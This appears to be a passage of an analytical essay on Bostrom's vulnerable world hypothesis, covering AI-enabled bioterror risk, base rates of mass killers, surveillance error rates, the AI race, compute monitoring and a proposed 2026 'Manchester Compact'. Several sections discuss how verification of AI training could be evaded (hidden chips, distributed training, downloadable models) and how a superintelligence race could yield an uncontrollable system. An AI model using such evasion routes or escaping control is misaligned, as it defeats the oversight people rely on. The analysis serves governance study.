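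A robot that can do the work of a trained technician would make tacit knowledge less important, but it might make attackers easier to catch. Most people could not afford the robot, so they would probably send their orders to a company that owned one. The company could check its customers and refuse suspicious work, much as Bostrom wants a few closely monitored companies to make DNA to order. Attackers could avoid these checks if robots became cheap and small enough to keep in a garage.

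The effect on the number of capable people therefore depends on who owns the machines. If a hundred companies run them and screen their customers well, automation could give biologists most of the benefit without making many more people dangerous. If some companies do not screen, attackers will look for them. Organized groups and governments could also buy their own machines, and automation might help them test many more designs than they could by hand.

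### How many people would do it

Bostrom puts the apocalyptic residual at more than one person in a million. He includes people with many possible motives, such as ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen. He also expects a first attack to give others the idea. He offers no measurement to support the figure, and the available evidence is indirect.

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is the clearest example of a group with apocalyptic aims. It had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its biological attacks killed nobody. It then made a nerve gas and used it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. Japanese courts sentenced 13 members to death, about one in ten million of Japan's population. That figure excludes followers who would have helped if asked, and people outside the sect with similar aims.

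Al-Qaeda killed almost 3,000 people on September 11, 2001, and also tried to develop anthrax. Bostrom thinks both groups would probably have used nuclear or biological weapons if they had obtained them. But al-Qaeda had political goals, and an uncontrollable pandemic would have killed its own supporters too. A group like that might be willing to destroy a city but not to release a pathogen that would spread everywhere.

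Another comparison is with people who kill strangers without belonging to any group. The Violence Project, a research center, compiled a database of 172 people who carried out mass public shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019, in attacks that each killed at least four people. About 70 percent of the attackers were suicidal before or during the attack, so the threat of punishment would have done little to deter most of them.

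That is about three attackers a year in a population that averaged roughly 260 million. Over 50 years, it comes to about one person in 1.6 million, close to Bostrom's figure. But most of these attackers had grievances against particular people or places, and many would not have killed a million strangers. If one in a hundred would have released a deadly pandemic, the share falls to one in 160 million, or about 50 people worldwide.

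Airline pilots are a useful test because each has the power to kill hundreds of people. Investigators concluded that pilots deliberately crashed a Mozambican airliner in 2013 and a Germanwings airliner in 2015, killing everyone aboard. Even if as many as a million people have flown airliners since 2000, that is two in a million, despite medical checks and years of training. Two cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but they make it unlikely that everyone with a respectable career is safe.

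Bostrom's figure seems reasonable for a weapon that destroys a city, but it may be much too high for a weapon that kills people everywhere. Very few people want a global catastrophe for its own sake. Many violent groups have other goals, such as territory or political change, and governments can sometimes deter or negotiate with them. People who do want everyone to die may also be worse at finding money and skilled partners.

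The table shows the expected number of attackers if one capable person in a million would act, and if only one in 100 million would.

| People able to attack | One in a million willing | One in 100 million willing |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 10 |

In the middle of the table, where 10 million people are capable, a low estimate of willingness reduces the chance of an attack from near certainty to about 10 percent. A low estimate is much less reassuring if a billion people become capable, or if a single successful attack is enough to kill billions.

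If people able to cause mass death attacked at the rate Americans commit mass shootings, 10 million of them would produce one attacker about every eight years on average. A society might use that time to build defenses against a weapon that destroys one city, but eight years would be very little time if the weapon could end civilization.

Attacks may have been rare so far because few people want to commit them. They may also have been rare because mass killing is harder than it looks, because the people who want it are incompetent, or because the police are better at stopping them than the public knows. AI would weaken the protection that comes from difficulty and incompetence. Wider access to AI would do less damage if the main reason is that few people want to attack.

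### Faster invention

AI also speeds up research, so it could bring new weapons and new protections sooner. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, with only high-level human guidance, trained an AI model that outperformed one recently published in *Science* despite being 100 times smaller. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses worked. No published study has shown people building and testing a new human pathogen designed by AI.

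The same abilities can help defenders. During the Covid pandemic, scientists used AI models of proteins to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines. More recently, researchers used AI to design more stable versions of a bird flu protein. But researchers also used a drug-discovery model to list tens of thousands of toxic molecules within hours. AI speeds up many inventions at once, and some of the useful ones bring dangerous ones with them, like balls tied together in Bostrom's urn.

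Faster research may help attackers more than defenders if protection still takes as long to deploy, a problem that also weakens Tabarrok's case for rapid progress. An attacker can skip the clinical trials needed to show that a vaccine is safe. Suppose designing a weapon and designing a vaccine against it each take five years, and the vaccine needs two more years of testing and distribution. If AI cuts both design times to six months, protection still arrives two years after the weapon, but governments have six months instead of five years to notice the project and prepare.

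AI could also shorten those two years, for example by helping to plan trials or run factories, but it cannot make a patient's immune system respond faster. That limit makes general defenses such as air filters and respirators more valuable, because people can have them ready before AI helps anyone design a pathogen.

### Whether AI is a black ball

If the only danger of AI were that it helps people make weapons, someone would still need a weapon capable of devastating civilization, and the technology behind that weapon would be the black ball rather than AI itself. AI could be a black ball in its own right if a race to build superintelligence led a developer to launch a system that nobody could control.

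AI makes other black balls more likely, because Bostrom's definition of a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how easy a technology is to use. If one in a million people able to make a certain pathogen would release it, and only 10,000 specialists could make it, there would probably be no attacker. If AI let 10 million people make it, there would almost certainly be several attackers, and the pathogen would have changed from a gray ball to a black one even though nobody had invented a new weapon.

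The evidence does not show that AI has already increased the number of people able to cause mass death. Novices using mid-2025 models were hardly more likely to finish the laboratory work than novices without them, and even the strongest models do not supply materials or a place to work. But newer models give better advice, people with some training can use it better than novices, and robots are starting to take over the manual work. AI is therefore likely to increase the number of people able to cause mass death, and the number of attackers will rise too unless developers, laboratories and suppliers can keep dangerous help from the few who would use it in an attack.

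## Whether policing and global governance could work in time and without tyranny

AI may enable more people to commit mass killings before defenses are ready. Preventive policing and global governance would then be the main remedies left. Both would have to be extremely reliable and would create powers that somebody could abuse.

### Missed plotters and false alarms

Suppose a surveillance system watches 8 billion people, of whom 8,000 are plotting mass murder. Using error rates invented for illustration, say it flags 99.9 percent of the plotters and 0.01 percent of everyone else. It would flag 7,992 plotters, miss eight, and wrongly flag about 800,000 innocent people, or about 100 for every plotter.

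If each of the eight destroyed a city, the loss would be terrible but far short of civilizational devastation. Missing eight people would be enough to cause that devastation if one person could release a pathogen that kills billions.

About 1 percent of the people the system flagged would be plotters, so the police would need to investigate before arresting anyone. Suppose an independent second check clears 99 percent of the innocent people but also mistakenly clears 1 percent of the plotters. The number of innocent suspects would fall from 800,000 to 8,000, but the police would miss 88 plotters instead of eight.

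These figures assume that the system judges each person once. If the false-alarm rate were instead 0.01 percent per day, about 3.6 percent of innocent people, or almost 290 million, would come under suspicion at least once a year.

Plots that took longer to prepare would be easier to catch. If the police had an independent 50 percent chance of noticing a plot each day, they would catch 99.9 percent of plots that took ten days, but only 75 percent of plots that took two.

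It would also be hard to confirm that the system worked as well as its designers hoped. To show with 95 percent confidence that it misses no more than one plotter in 1,000, they would have to test it on about 3,000 real plotters without a miss. Actors could stand in for plotters, but real plotters might behave differently. Also, a trick that fooled the system once could work for everyone who learned it.

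### Is the danger growing?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post about Bostrom's paper, he writes that many people in technology believe guns, germs, planes and hacking are having this effect, but that he has never seen a data series showing it. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. Sandberg looked for a trend and found no strong one. By one index, an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

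Some cases fit Kelly's claim well. In 2003 an arsonist with a container of flammable liquid killed 192 people on the subway in Daegu, South Korea, more than the Germanwings pilot killed with an airliner in 2015.

However, Bostrom's hypothesis is about future inventions, and a discovery like "easy nukes" could suddenly end a flat trend. The flat trend is still some evidence against the idea that destruction gets steadily easier. It makes the hypothesis somewhat less likely and so weakens, but does not remove, the case for surveillance.

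Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". For any extreme scenario in which stronger governance saves the world, someone can offer another in which it ruins the world, and the two are very hard to weigh against each other. Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance and global governance because he considers them well known. Hanson objects that anyone who searches for unfamiliar benefits of stronger governance should search for unfamiliar harms too. He suspects that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, citing the policy world's response to extreme predictions about nanotechnology. He would rather improve governance first, so that expanding it does less harm.

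### Could a world state be the greater danger?

Tabarrok argues that a global surveillance state could increase the risk of catastrophe. To protect people, it would first have to stay in power, which would give it reasons to crush dissent and find scapegoats. If 15 percent of the world's people resisted and the state killed them, the killings would meet Bostrom's definition of civilizational devastation. The state might also block useful inventions, including defenses, because new industries create new rivals for power. Tabarrok adds that governments often fail to solve problems they have the power to solve. For example, many subsidize fossil fuels and harmful farming because small groups profit.

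Bostrom discusses a similar danger in a note. Mass killing usually provokes revolts and ruins the economy, which gives rulers a reason to avoid it. AI police and robot workers could remove both restraints. But he thinks they would often weaken the motive for mass killing too, because a ruler could keep power without killing anyone, and a rich automated economy could support everybody cheaply. This argument applies better to rulers who want power or money than to rulers who hate part of the population.

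Some simple arithmetic shows what the disagreement depends on. Let p be the yearly chance of devastation without a surveillance state, r the share of that risk the state would remove, and t the yearly chance that the state itself would devastate civilization. For small risks, the state makes people safer only if

r · p > t.

If p is 1 percent and r is 90 percent, t must be below 0.9 percent. If the chance that the world faces such a danger is only 10 percent, t must be below 0.09 percent.

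History gives a very rough estimate of t. The clearest case since 1945 of a government killing more than 15 percent of its own people is the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. About 1.5 to 2 million of the country's nearly 8 million people died under its rule between 1975 and 1979. One case in roughly 12,000 country-years is a rate of less than 0.01 percent a year. But few of those countries' governments watched their citizens closely, and the rate among the most totalitarian regimes alone could be tens of times higher. The Khmer Rouge also fell because Vietnam invaded, whereas a world government would have no neighbor to overthrow it.

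Bostrom acknowledges that a world government captured by a harmful ideology or interest group might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better system.

People could try to limit the danger by making the powers temporary, especially if they expected defenses within a few years, but temporary powers can last. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France kept a state of emergency for almost two years and then wrote some of its powers into ordinary law.

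### Whether oppression creates attackers

Ćirković argues that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant part of the apocalyptic residual. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye, an astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, and years later she invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance becomes oppressive, oppression creates more people who want destruction, and their plots seem to justify more surveillance. He recommends work on deradicalization and policies that make totalitarianism less likely.

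His main example is fictional, and he does not measure the effect, but we can calculate how large it would have to be to outweigh the benefit of catching plotters. If surveillance multiplies the number of plotters by m and catches a share c of them, the number still free changes by a factor of m(1 − c). To reduce that number, a system that doubles the number of plotters must catch more than half of them, and one that multiplies them by ten must catch more than 90 percent.

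The Ye Wenjie effect is therefore a strong objection to surveillance that is oppressive and ineffective. If the system caught 99.9 percent of plotters, doubling their number would leave 16 free instead of eight, still far fewer than the original 8,000. Insiders are a harder problem because a surveillance service would have to trust many of its own staff, much as the military did when it gave Ye access to the powerful transmitter that let her do so much harm.

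### Whose security?

Hobson and Corry question who would decide what counts as protecting humanity. They warn that "existential security" could become the work of a global security elite and serve the most powerful states in the name of humanity. They also distinguish threats, which are direct and urgent, from risks, which may be distant and uncertain. If governments treat every risk as a threat, they can justify emergency measures almost anywhere and for any length of time.

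Ćirković thinks Hobson and Corry misunderstand Bostrom, whose remedies become more severe only as the danger grows. But someone still has to judge how great the danger is. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, five states may keep nuclear weapons while the others promise not to build them and accept inspections. The treaty has probably made nuclear war less likely, and it also favors the states that already had the bomb. A global authority over other dangerous technologies could have the same two effects.

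In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp use the term "response risk" for the possibility that scholars of human extinction will recommend measures that do more harm than good. They want these scholars to state their moral and factual assumptions openly and make their judgments more democratic. Democratic control would help more with slow decisions, such as which technologies to monitor, than in an emergency that left only hours to act.

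### Surveillance that protects liberty

Nielsen hopes for "provably beneficial surveillance", which would have to leave everyone at least as free as they are today. Nobody can prove a claim about the real world the way they prove a theorem, so by "provably" he means mathematical proof where possible and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere.

He offers the idea as a counterpart to provably safe AI, which he thinks helps only if the people building superintelligence are well-intentioned. Surveillance tends toward monopoly more than computing does. Critics of surveillance fear such a monopoly most, but it also means that a good design could protect people even from developers who ignored safety.

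Nielsen observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet such companies seem to have done individuals surprisingly little harm. Past surveillance systems had little outside oversight, rarely divided the work among groups with different motives, and often faced no real competition. Nielsen finds this encouraging because it leaves designers obvious improvements to try. But he does not propose a design, and he remains very hesitant about ubiquitous surveillance.

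Some pieces of such a system exist. Nielsen mentions Signal, a messaging app whose operators try to put users first. When American prosecutors demanded a user's data in 2016, Signal could give them only the dates when the user had created the account and last connected. Signal shows how to protect privacy, but it does not look for dangerous acts.

Other tools allow limited searches of encrypted data. Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum showed in 2014 how police could compare encrypted lists of the phones near several crime scenes and learn only which phones appeared on more than one list. SecureDNA, a nonprofit, uses cryptography to check DNA orders for dangerous sequences without seeing the orders. Its screening is close to what Nielsen wants, but it covers only companies that choose to use it or that governments require to screen.

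Cryptography can show that software searches only for what is on a list, but it cannot ensure that the list stays the same. In 2021 Apple announced software that would compare photos being uploaded to its cloud service with a list of known images of child abuse. Apple's reviewers would have seen nothing until an account had about 30 matches. Critics objected that governments might demand that other images be added to the list, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

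All these search tools also need a precise description of what to look for. Investigators can list the genetic sequences of known pathogens, but not every way a person might prepare an attack with ordinary materials.

### What AI adds to state surveillance

AI makes it much cheaper for governments to examine the data they collect. The Stasi had about 90,000 full-time employees for 16 million people. At that ratio, watching 8 billion people would take about 45 million.

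A shortage of human listeners no longer protects people's privacy, because an AI model could read transcripts of everything they say. If a person speaks 16,000 words a day, that is roughly 7.7 million tokens (short pieces of text) a year. Cheap models in 2025 cost about $0.10 per million tokens read, so reading everyone's speech would cost about $0.77 per person, or $6 billion worldwide, each year. Recording and transcribing the speech would cost extra, and video would cost much more.

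Police already get good results from AI that recognizes faces. The Metropolitan Police in London reported in 2025 that its live facial recognition cameras had scanned more than three million faces in a year, leading to 962 arrests and only ten false alerts. That is about three false alerts per million faces, far fewer than the 100 per million (0.01 percent) in the illustration. However, eight of the ten people affected were Black. The cameras also only look for people already on a watch list, which is much easier than recognizing someone's intentions.

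Governments also want AI for political control. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government entities. One user had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of the movements of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The request is not evidence that such a system would work.

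The evidence from 2025 therefore supports the fear of oppression more than the hope of stopping mass murder. A system that makes many mistakes can still frighten a government's critics, but catching everyone with a deadly pathogen requires extraordinary accuracy.

### The AI race as a Type-2a danger

Even perfect policing of individuals would not stop governments and companies from taking excessive risks with AI. The race to build superintelligence that Bostrom describes in note 29 is a Type-2a danger because incentives drive it, even if no participant wants a disaster.

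An invented example with two developers illustrates the incentives. Each values winning safely at 100, a safe win by its rival at 20, and a disaster at 0. Launching early beats a rival who waits but creates a 20 percent chance of disaster. Waiting adds no risk. If both make the same choice, each is equally likely to win. The table shows a developer's expected value.

| Developer's choice | Rival waits | Rival launches early |
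|---|---|---|
| Wait | 60 | 16 |
| Launch early | 80 | 48 |

Each developer expects a higher payoff from launching early, whatever its rival does. Both therefore launch early, and each expects 48 instead of the 60 it would expect if both waited.

Now suppose better safety research halves the danger of an early launch to 10 percent. Launching early is then worth 90 if the rival waits and 54 if the rival also launches, while waiting is still worth only 60 and 18 in the same two cases. The research is very valuable, but the incentive to launch early remains. Developers might even use the improvement as a reason to launch sooner. Protective technology would end the conflict only if it made a safe launch as fast as an unsafe one.

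An enforceable agreement changes the incentive to launch early. Suppose inspectors might stop an early launch, after which the rival would win safely. If the chance of stopping it is above one in three, a developer whose rival is waiting no longer gains by launching early. Companies and governments with ordinary motives respond to a moderate chance of failure, which people in the apocalyptic residual might ignore. Inspections could therefore reduce the danger even if they were far less reliable than a system for catching every bioterrorist, though one missed launch could be enough for disaster.

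In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled teams that could work faster by taking less care. They found that the danger rose as the teams learned more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a stronger reason to cut corners. Inspections should therefore come with an agreement that limits what developers may do, because only publishing who is ahead could make the race more dangerous.

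### Monitoring computing power

AI is easier to monitor than Bostrom's "easy nukes", which would require only glass, metal and a battery. Training the most capable models takes many thousands of specialized chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features. A data center with 100,000 chips is hard to hide because it might use about 140 megawatts of electricity, more than 100,000 American homes use.

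*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute research agenda by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, proposes an "Off Switch" that would use this advantage. It would consist of the technology, laws and institutions that governments would need to halt dangerous AI development everywhere if they chose to. Barnett and Scher want to build it before there is agreement on a halt, much as Bostrom argues for building surveillance early. They also describe a world without an agreement, in which countries slow one another's AI development by threatening sabotage. For that to work, AI projects would need security that keeps out terrorists but that rival governments can still breach.

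Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes one of several methods that could help verify an agreement. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would choose chips at random, and the developer would have to show training records that match the fingerprints. If a country had a million chips and secretly used 10,000 of them for a forbidden project, inspecting 300 at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 10,000.

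Chips can also help reveal their location. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers a message within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of the sender. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, said in December 2025 that it had built optional software that checks location in roughly this way.

Most of the full system does not exist yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, describes six partly independent layers of verification, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programs for whistleblowers. The layers could compensate for one another's failures, but the paper concludes that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against serious attempts to cheat. Barnett and Scher list about 400 open research questions on AI governance, many of them about how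 to design and enforce a halt.

Cheaper training makes inspection harder. Kembery cites an estimate of a thousandfold fall in cost over five years, or about three-quarters each year. If the number of chips fell as fast as the cost, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 100 in five years. Those 100 chips would use less electricity than a large supermarket. If they were hidden among a million others, inspectors who checked 300 chips would have a 3 percent chance of finding one. They would have to check about 30,000 to have a 95 percent chance.

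Developers may also be able to spread training over several places instead of using one large building. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on computers across three continents, though this model was far smaller than the leading ones.

Monitoring is weakest once people can download a finished model. A single server with eight advanced chips can run DeepSeek's R1, whose trained parameters have been public since January 2025. Inspectors can still watch for the training of more capable models. But if a downloadable model could help someone kill millions, governments would have to inspect huge numbers of private computers or watch the people who use them. Monitoring a few hundred data centers threatens liberty much less, so governments have a strong reason to act while training still depends on those centers.

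A global power to halt AI could become oppressive too. Barnett and Scher rate their preferred plan as low risk for loss of control of AI, misuse and war, but medium risk for locking in a bad political order. They also say a halt might have to last decades, which would make it harder to keep such a power from growing.

### The Manchester Compact

The United Kingdom has begun to test whether governments would accept even a mild form of global governance for AI. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems and that nations must urgently unite behind this principle, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office. He said self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)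 reports.

UK Prime Minister Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). It would also cover beneficial uses of AI. These measures include no limit on computing power and no penalty for countries that break their promises.

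The central principle is also hard to verify. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter to Burnham from the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute, in which they wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. Governments could therefore sign a promise of human control in good faith without knowing how to keep it. Incident reports and independent checks are more useful in the short term, because outsiders can tell whether a company has filed a report or let inspectors in.

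Earlier attempts give little reason to expect quick agreement. Britain and the United States refused to sign the final statement at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, as ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reported. At the G20 summit in Johannesburg that November, which President Trump did not attend, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi proposed a global compact on AI and said that humans must keep ultimate responsibility for decisions. The Deccan Herald noted that the proposal went against the position of the United States, which had rejected centralized international control of AI.

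The G20 has already produced another kind of compact under American leadership. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), issued in North Carolina in September, opens with productivity, competitiveness and economic growth. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a global agreement later that month. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists the obstacles as American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable.

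Governments can act quickly when they see their own security at stake. In 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take its latest models offline to comply with export controls, which the company considered unwarranted. The trade publication Capacity reports that French President Emmanuel Macron welcomed the recognition that such models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist". The episode is evidence that a government can stop a powerful company under its authority, but not that it would let foreign inspectors decide when to do so.

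Britain is prioritising an international agreement on AI regulation over dedicated legislation, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger rules at home (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). If the talks drag on, the country may have neither for some time.

It would be progress after Paris if the United States and China both signed a statement of principles. But the compact would reduce the incentive to race only if its independent checks covered the leading developers in both countries, and if a developer that failed a check could not launch.
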